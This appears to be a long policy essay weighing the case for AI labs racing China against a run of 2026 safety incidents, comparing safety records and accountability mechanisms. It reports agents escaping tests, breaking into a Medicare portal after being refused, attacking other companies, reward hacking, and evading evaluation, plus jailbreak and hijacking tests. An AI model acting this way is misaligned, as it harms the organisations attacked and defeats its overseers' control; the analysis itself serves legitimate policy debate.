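A single incident weakens the case for racing mostly by removing a reason to trust the developer's safety. If a developer has one breakout, finds the cause and fixes it, it can no longer cite the failed barrier as a safeguard, but the estimate of how dangerous it is need not rise much. The loss of confidence in the tests that gave no warning is larger than the harm the incidents did. Anthropic's audits missed behaviour that appeared in four of its models, so a clean audit of any other model from the same period is also weaker evidence of safety.

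Incidents begin to outweigh the case for racing when they recur, because recurrence shows how the company responds. OpenAI's agents left notes and reached the internet in May, compromised an internal service in June, returned to the internet within days of the July repair, and then attacked another company. This is evidence that the company's repairs lag behind its models. Since the release schedule played a part, the added danger probably deserves the greater weight given to faults caused by racing. But nobody can say how much these incidents raise the chance of catastrophe, so they don't establish that racing is now the greater evil.

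If a company knew about an incident and concealed it, that would almost entirely undermine its case for racing an authoritarian rival, because outsiders would have to reconsider what all its earlier silences meant. Nobody has established that any of the American developers did this. The team that saw the message board in May did not get the news to the leaders who needed it, which is an organisational failure. The gap between the 27 cases OpenAI published and the 80 California alleges is more troubling, but it might reflect different definitions or unfinished inquiries, and the higher number came from OpenAI itself. If California proves that the company chose to withhold serious cases, the public would have to assume that its published record covers only about a third of the cases, and possibly the least serious ones.

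A developer that scales up after a safety incident may forfeit its case for racing a rival. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and seven weeks later it began releasing a more capable model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's finding that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both companies strengthened their safeguards and paused some work. But Anthropic had not found a single root cause of the reasoning behind the Mythos 5 attack, even though more alignment training seemed to reduce it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic's safety work kept up, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration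 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A developer that keeps scaling after such a warning may still be choosing the lesser evil, but the warning changes its degree of fault. Criminal law treats a person who fails to notice a risk as negligent, and one who knows about a serious risk and disregards it without good reason as reckless. Before July, OpenAI's leaders could say they had not understood what the agents were doing. If a stronger swarm now escapes because the company left a known weakness unrepaired, it can't present the emergency as one it had no part in causing, least of all to Hugging Face.

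The agents in July wrote down their plans on a message board and in reasoning that investigators could study. Astra's test results suggest that later models may leave less evidence, which could make the next warning harder to interpret. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

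## The safety record of Chinese developers

Every lapse described so far happened at an American company. How much these lapses weaken the case for racing depends on how a Chinese winner would behave. The evidence about Chinese developers is thinner, and much of it comes from foreigners who test the finished models without seeing how the companies work.

The best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi), Tencent (Hy) and Zhipu (GLM), which calls itself Z.ai abroad. They release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models instead, which lets them filter requests and watch for misuse.

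### What they publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch day, and no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

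The 3.6% figure is easy to misread. Companies often release a model in several sizes and versions, and few people would expect a safety report for each. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it gives no American percentage for comparison. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

The weight of a missing safety report as evidence of carelessness depends on how often a careful company would also publish nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful Chinese developer publishes safety results for three models in ten, since few competitors expect it to, and a careless one for one in twenty. A missing report then raises the odds that the developer is careless by only about a third, whereas a published one multiplies the odds that it is careful by six. A hundred releases without reports from one company are not a hundred times as much evidence, because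 they probably all follow from one decision not to publish.

The lack of safety frameworks is harder to excuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu among the companies that have never published one. Zhipu had promised to do so when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, but half a year later the company still had no published framework. By the standard applied to the American companies, this is a lapse too, since Zhipu never carried out its promise, whereas Anthropic kept the one it deleted for more than two years.

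### The AI Safety Index

The Index grades American and Chinese companies on the same scale. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The Institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

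| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
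| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. But the American scores differ from one another by twice as much, and xAI scores below both Zhipu and Alibaba. This spread matters because, when the risk is loss of control, a group of companies is hardly safer than its least careful member. A defender of racing who cites Anthropic's score has to explain why Anthropic, rather than xAI, would finish first.

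Existential safety, the domain most directly related to loss of control, covers a company's strategy, monitoring and research for keeping very capable systems in check. No company got better than a D+, and Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies received an F. Of the four domains in the table, risk assessment has the widest gap between the two countries' best companies, because the Chinese developers reported little or no testing for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu, for instance, published GLM-5's score on finding software flaws, but to advertise the model's ability rather than to assess its risk.

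The Institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them, and this hurts Chinese companies more. Some of the indicators also suit Western companies, such as whether a company reports to a G7 scheme, has signed the European Union's code of practice, or endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. To reduce the bias, the Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit companies that make open models. All three Chinese companies in the Index also make open models.

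The evidence also ends about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, the joint highest grade in that domain, therefore does not cover the tests those agents escaped from.

### Refusing dangerous requests

Most outside tests of Chinese models measure whether they refuse to help with a crime. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When tested with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95 to 100% of tests, against 5 to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were far easier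 for an attacker to hijack by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

DeepSeek's next generation of models did no better. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get DeepSeek V4 Pro to help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had either missed a publicly known vulnerability or not bothered to fix it.

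Zhipu did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working exploit without an openly criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

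The setup of CAISI's comparison favours the American companies. CAISI tested their products as the public uses them, with extra filters around the model, but ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might add to its own service. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Zhipu's service might have given different results. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair as a measure of how careful Zhipu is. If anything, though, it understates the danger to everyone else, since a criminal can download the model as CAISI did and then strip out its refusals altogether.

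In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But the testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models used for comparison, to measure their full ability, so the test can't show how much more the American products would have refused.

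CAISI is hardly neutral, since it describes its work as including efforts to "advance American leadership in AI". FAR.AI, the research non-profit that ran the DeepSeek V4 Pro test, has no such mission, and it found the same weakness. Part of the difference also comes from open release rather than nationality. The startup Gray Swan tested how often attackers could hijack various models within 15 tries, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the highest rate, 94.3%, was for an open model from the American company Nvidia.

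### Keeping control of the system

A failure to refuse and a loss of control are almost opposite faults. A model that explains nerve agents to anybody who asks is doing what its user wants, whereas OpenAI's agents in July were doing something nobody wanted. One of the Index's reviewers says that some of the worst harms so far have come from models that comply "too well". So a company can be good at preventing one fault and bad at preventing the other. Anthropic's models are among the hardest to misuse, yet several broke into other organisations' systems. Likewise, DeepSeek's poor refusals don't show that its agents would escape.

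The two faults are somewhat related. A company that leaves a public jailbreak open has probably not spent heavily on monitoring its own agents, because monitoring is harder than fixing a jailbreak and brings in no customers. This is a guess about priorities, and direct evidence would be much better.

Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking come closest. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, much as the agents in July cheated at ExploitGym. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open models from Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, along with one from Nvidia. But xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. On this measure OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of all other developers, including American ones. Their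 lead may be partly an artefact, since Astra often recognises that it is being tested.

Chinese researchers have begun to look for the same problems. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column from 1 December, describes a Shanghai laboratory's tests of five leading open models, which found that the basic components of a loss of control were already present and could be measured. Thorbecke adds that DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. FAR.AI had found the same model's misuse safeguards nearly useless, so anyone who judged DeepSeek only by the model's refusals would have missed its work on loss of control.

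At least one Chinese incident is public. Alibaba's agents acted without permission, and the Index's reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed it". One known case is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, for the same reasons that apply to American incidents. Chinese models have also had fewer opportunities to cause trouble. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. An agent would need roughly these skills to repeat the attack on Hugging Face, so the next generation of Chinese models may provide better evidence, possibly through an accident.

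### Rules and their enforcement

Binding national rules on generative AI require Chinese developers to register their algorithms, assess the security of a service before offering it to the public, label AI output, record the sources of their training data and make their models refuse certain requests. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service, remove its app from the stores or revoke its licence, and serious offenders can go to prison. A recommended national standard explains how to do the security assessment. It carries no penalties of its own, but companies have little choice about following it because regulators use it to judge whether they have obeyed the binding rules.

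Very little of this law addresses the dangers cited in the case for racing. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard explicitly addressed the risks of the most capable models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities evaluators should worry about, but its specific requirements cover only help with cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires an advance assessment of high-risk applications but doesn't specify which risks to assess, and its rule doesn't cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, which are based elsewhere. The central government's AI Safety Governance Framework goes furthest, but it isn't law. Version 2.0 asked developers to test regularly for signs of a loss of control, and Thorbecke writes that version 3.0, from September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control as a risk.

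Evidence of enforcement is mostly indirect. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in the model's Chinese answers and little in its English, Spanish or Arabic ones. Evidently a Chinese developer can control a model's behaviour closely when its government cares about the result. There is no sign yet of similar pressure over weapons or runaway agents, and officials would first need a binding rule to enforce.

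The Institute finds it unclear whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. American experience since 2023 gives some reason to doubt the promises. Chinese companies at least have a practical motive to follow draft rules, because those rules may soon become law. Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of an AI system.

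### Signs of change, and suspicion

Thorbecke argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent tests for the most serious risks, which no major Chinese company had done before. Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu ran security reviews and then released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest model closed.

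These steps are more than talk, because a company gives something up when it weakens or delays a product, although Alibaba may also hope to earn more from a model that nobody can download. Most of the steps came after the SemiAnalysis count and all came after the Index's cut-off, so both measures are already somewhat out of date, but the steps still amount to only a few months of announcements. Thorbecke doubts that the trend will be enough, but she thinks Beijing has a strong motive to continue, because a ruling party so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines that escape its control.

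Chinese state media have meanwhile treated American warnings about the same danger as a sales tactic. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times six days after Amodei's September essay, pointed out that the essay appeared the day after reporters revealed Anthropic's plan to raise about $100 billion by selling shares. It added that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. One analyst said that the American executives wanted to go "from racers to rule-setters", and another that compulsory testing and audits would slow newcomers more than the established leaders. The newspaper also quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal regulatory capture.

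The complaint about newcomers is fair, since the cost of an audit is a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic. The charge of hypocrisy was stronger in September than it is now, because Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. But a warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true, and an executive with shares to sell gains little from telling buyers that his product might kill them. The newspaper's suspicion matters because if Chinese engineers came to believe that loss of control was an American marketing story, they would take fewer precautions, and r, the chance of catastrophe if the rival is first, would rise. American companies make that suspicion more believable when they call for caution and then miss their own safety promises. The tests at DeepSeek and Tencent suggest that the engineers don't share it.

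### What this says about r

Chinese developers are clearly less careful about publication and refusals, but neither is much evidence about r. Criminals can already download the open Chinese models whether or not America races, so the danger from those models raises the expected harm on both sides of the comparison. Such danger would add to r if a Chinese company reached the most powerful AI first and then released that system openly. Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed suggests that companies may stop releasing models openly as the models become more valuable.

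The difference between the two countries may also be small compared with the danger common to the technology. The Index's grades for existential safety, where no company scores above a D+, support this view, as do the breakouts at the American companies with the best scores. This view doesn't by itself defeat the case for racing, but it changes the reasons for it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.30 when the racer is first and 0.33 when the rival is, and the illustrative example's other numbers are unchanged, racing is still justified if it adds less than about ten percentage points to the racer's own risk. If the rival's abuse of power would do harm of only 0.1 instead of 0.3, that allowance falls to about three points. The justification then comes almost entirely from the claim that China would use its power worse, rather than from the claim that American engineers are more careful.

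Outsiders cannot yet tell, though, how Chinese and American developers compare in controlling the systems themselves. The only direct evidence is one startup's benchmark, a handful of Chinese studies and one known incident at Alibaba. This doesn't show that the two sides are equal, but it does mean that an American company, which bears the burden of proof, can't treat a high r as an established fact.

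The case for racing is less sensitive to r, the danger from the rival, than the argument about China would suggest. In the illustrative example, if r is 0.10, the same as the racer's own starting risk, racing stops being the lesser evil when the racer's risk passes about 0.218. If r is 0.30, that threshold rises to about 0.292. Tripling the danger from the rival therefore raises the threshold by only about seven percentage points, because the danger that racing adds also applies where the racer would have been first anyway. A company that has let its own safety standards slip can't offset much of the added risk by showing that Chinese standards are worse.

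The developer that matters for r is also a hypothetical one that has caught up, perhaps by adopting American methods, rather than any company as it is today. In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Amodei worried that what China built might not be safe, but he also said he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy Anthropic's techniques for making models more reliable. Such copying would make a Chinese victory less dangerous and give American companies less reason to hurry.

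## Who holds the racer to account

The record of Chinese developers bears on whether the racer is safer than the rival. The case for racing also needs the racer to be more accountable, and its defenders tend to take this for granted because American companies work in a democracy. But voters don't run AI companies. A company is accountable only if someone outside it can do four things:

- find out what it has done, including what it would rather keep quiet;
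- demand an answer from a person with the authority to give one;
- impose a cost;
- stop the project.

"Outside" here means having income and standing that don't depend on the company's success. An outsider's other powers depend largely on being able to find out what happened, since nobody can question a company about an accident they have never heard of. Against the worst dangers, the power to stop the project matters most, because a fine after a catastrophe comes too late.

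### The Medicare break-in

One of the 2026 incidents is a good case for applying these tests, because the victim was a government with its own parliament, police and intelligence agency. In June, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it moved on to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

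When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, then wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information it did reach included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

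Nobody noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI found it while searching billions of old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the break-in on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Nobody knew about it for up to 54 of those days, only OpenAI knew for at least 29, and Australian officials had the email for the last 14.

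Australia found out about the break-in only because OpenAI emailed the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that it might not have come to light otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks of silence "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Sam Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Nothing published suggests that Altman knew about the break-in by then, but OpenAI had a better way to reach the government than a public inbox.

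Officials weren't eager to publish either. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to make anything public without mutual consent. The vulnerability was in his agency's own ageing server, so he had reasons to want control of the news. His message became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the government had to table almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. Such forced disclosure is an advantage of democracy, though the documents revealed more about the government's conduct than about OpenAI's.

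A parliamentary committee of 12 members also questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised. He said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it was better to give victims partial information early. He also told the committee that the share of OpenAI's computing power spent on improving alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". That is more than OpenAI ever disclosed about its Superalignment pledge, but the committee could not check the figure.

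OpenAI seems to have changed its behaviour somewhat amid the questioning. When another of its agents broke into a system in New South Wales, the company told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI faced no legal penalty. Marles said in September that the break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, but the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI was embarrassed, and it is spending more than half a million US dollars a day reviewing old runs. However, that review covers incidents worldwide and has led the company to notify more than 100 organisations.

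Nobody in Australia could have stopped the project. The agent was working on an internal test, so even a ban on OpenAI's products in Australia would not have prevented the break-in. The Australian government is also in a poor position to threaten AI companies because it needs their cooperation. Its own security agencies have urged it to let these companies train models in the country, so that the government gains "access and influence".

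Australia has since tried to close some of these gaps. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose findings it has not released. They include a requirement to report AI incidents within a set time and a possible offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties, but the legislation won't reach Parliament until 2027.

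The review also suggested protecting companies that report promptly, and there is a good argument for this. If a government would discover only one hidden break-in in twenty by itself, a company that hides one can expect to pay, on average, a twentieth of the penalty for hiding it. Reporting is then cheaper only if the penalty for concealment is more than twenty times what a report costs the company, so the state has to punish concealment very heavily or go easy on companies that come forward. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can ever be high enough for companies this rich. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes his view that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The proposed offence, however, is aimed at the company, as the review describes it.

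### Boards, shareholders and courts

A developer's board members are the people closest to its decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. But the trust's members depend on the company for most of their information and are not accountable to voters.

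In November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Any board that wants to halt a project against its chief executive's will now has to take into account the employees and investors who expect to profit from the project.

Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed its shares in November 2026. A listed company must publish audited accounts and describe its serious risks, and investors can sue if its executives mislead them. This gives outsiders another way to learn about the company. But shareholders can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could add $15 billion to its value by hurrying a release, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage and bankrupts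 it. The shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so they gain on average from hurrying, while the expected damage to everyone is $100 billion. The owners bear a smaller share of the damage as the possible disaster gets larger. Still, a listed company can be cautious. Anthropic delayed training its next model in the same month that it listed.

Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath, which no safety institute can do. They can also order a company to stop a practice. California's lawsuit may settle whether OpenAI left serious cases out of its public count of incidents. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman over the safety of ChatGPT and minors' access to it.

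Lawsuits are a limited check because people must know they have been harmed before they can sue. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to warn about its models' intrusions had noticed nothing, so without the warning they would have had no reason to sue. Courts also usually act after the harm, and plaintiffs can't collect more in damages than the company owns. Those last two limits hardly matter for a break-in at a statistics portal, but for a catastrophe they make the threat of a lawsuit almost worthless, unless a judge steps in beforehand on evidence that few outsiders have.

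### Regulators and the White House Accord

No federal law regulates AI models in the United States. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. Several states have passed transparency laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei, whose company supported all three, says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

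Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki. The definition of an incident probably explains this. California's law, as signed in 2025, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also covers some kinds of deception by a model. Agents that break into computers without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the law. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

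The European Union has stricter rules, requiring developers of the riskiest general models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. If Australia had had the same rule, OpenAI's notice would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it sent one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, so the public can't tell whether the company met the deadline. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and to have a model withdrawn from the European market. Of these regulators, the Commission comes closest to being able to stop a project, but taking a model off the market does little about one that its developer is still testing in San Francisco.

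Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough. He wants the United States to regulate AI much as it regulates aircraft, with outside experts testing every model above a certain size for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. He adds that this power would need safeguards against political favouritism, since officials could use it to punish a company they disliked.

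Such a system would do better on all four tests than anything America has now. Its main gap is that it focuses on the release of models, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in internal tests. A regulator would need some authority over how companies run their most capable models in private.

Amodei also says he did not ask for binding rules earlier because legislators who write rules before they understand a danger may burden companies with pointless work. He says this happened at Anthropic under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort. Companies can correct a voluntary policy quickly, while laws are slow to change. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes. But the same flexibility allowed Anthropic to delete its promise to halt, so the parts of a policy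 that protect the public from the company should be the hardest to change.

The most prominent American response is much softer. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could uncover a good deal, but the Accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the findings would break no law. The only penalty would be bad publicity, if the public found out.

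| Who | Find out | Demand an answer | Impose a cost | Stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | Mostly what managers report | Yes | Can dismiss executives | On paper |
| Shareholders | What the company must file | Yes, mainly about money | Can sell or sue | Rarely |
| Courts | Once somebody sues | Yes, under oath | Damages, up to what the company owns | By order, usually after harm |
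| California's SB 53 | Safety policies and a narrow class of incidents | Partly | Small fines | No |
| EU AI Act | Incident reports within days | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover | Only on the European market |
| White House Accord | Through an auditor | Only if the company agrees | Publicity | No |

Several of these checks also depend on one another. If a company does not report an incident, its board, investors and the courts may all be unaware of it, so six institutions can provide much less oversight than six independent checks would.

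### A company that judges itself the safest

Outsiders can seldom stop a developer, so much depends on how honestly it judges itself. The clearest account of how that judgment can go wrong comes from a former employee of Anthropic, the company with the best claim to be careful. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He credits it with useful safety research and with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run.

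Zarkesh's argument starts from the sincerity of the people at Anthropic. If they believe the company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, and so does giving up a safety measure that would slow it down. Zarkesh thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He says he gradually became disturbed by how strong a reason the company seemed to need before it would risk falling behind.

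He adds that the belief depends on a low opinion of competitors. Much of Anthropic's reason for pushing ahead is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so any good news about OpenAI weakens that reason. "The more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors, the harder" it is, he says, to defend its own acceleration on grounds of safety. People who have built their identity on doing good also find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh says he did not see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had described the same pattern. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that people there believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only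 We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic may still be right that it is the safest. A biased belief can be true, and OpenAI's executives did put a release date ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. The letter is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false, just as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall weakens the reason to think the wall is red. Suppose that staff at the most careful company would think it the most careful nine times in ten, and that staff at any other company would think the same of their own employer six times in ten. Learning that a company's staff believe this then multiplies the odds that they are right by only 1.5. Staff at several companies may each believe that theirs is the most careful, though at most one group can be right.

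Like OpenAI, any company that justifies racing by pointing to China has a motive to think the worst of China, because a milder view would leave it with less excuse. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's hawkish attitude to China and to its American competitors has already made cooperation harder. This is the weakest part of his letter, because he doesn't cite a specific negotiation as an example.

Anthropic's defenders reasonably reply that outsiders can correct the company's bias in judging itself. Its reputation doesn't rest only on its own opinion, since outside experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute gave it the highest score. It has also agreed to embed evaluators. If METR or a government institute concluded that Anthropic handled its models no more safely than OpenAI did, its staff would find it hard to keep believing that it was safer.

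This reply is right about facts that an evaluator can measure, but Zarkesh's doubt is about what happens afterwards. He expects ambiguities and judgement calls to remain whoever does the evaluating, and each company will read them in its own favour. His example is the choice of a yardstick for a joint slowdown. On 22 November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, a measure of progress that companies normally guard closely, and proposed sharing safety metrics across the industry. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but he admits that OpenAI may favour a yardstick that helps it compete. He also accepts that the figures are a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that there are reasonable objections to almost any alternative. A company that wants to keep going will therefore almost always have a reasonable objection, and may not be able to tell whether it would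 have raised that objection if the scheme had favoured it.

Independent evaluation also has to cover every company to test a claim about which one is safest, and its findings need to have consequences. An evaluator who can only publish informs outsiders, but the company still decides how the findings affect its next model unless someone else has the power to decide.

### How bad unchecked power would be

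So far the question has been who could restrain a careless developer. The harm a winner would do with an AI it fully controls (E for the racer and D for the rival in the inequality) depends even more directly on accountability.

Amodei worries about companies like his own holding such power. In his January essay he says that AI companies run the datacentres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Axios quotes his warning that they could use their products to "brainwash" those users. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer in February that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident". In his policy essay he recalls the East India Company, a trading firm that took on some of the powers of a state, and worries that neither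 companies nor governments can safely take full charge of what is coming.

Amodei is nearly as wary of democratic governments. A fully automated army of drones might obey an unlawful order that soldiers may refuse, and an AI that analyses everybody's data could infer what each citizen thinks. Existing American law already lets agencies buy personal data from private brokers and analyse it in bulk. He wants to close that loophole, ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and give courts a way to switch such systems off. The United States has adopted none of this yet, so a low value for E assumes reforms that a racer can't take for granted.

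In China the party-state could use the same tools with less to stop it. Nobody can vote it out, and no independent court can order it to switch a system off. But it has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. No American law gives a regulator comparable power over an AI model. If Chinese leaders decided that a laboratory was about to lose control of its systems, they could probably close it within days.

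People can hold a developer to account for a safety failure only if they hear about it in time. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory may reasonably fear the same for reporting a runaway AI agent. An American engineer has better protection, or at least can take the story to a newspaper, as OpenAI's employees did.

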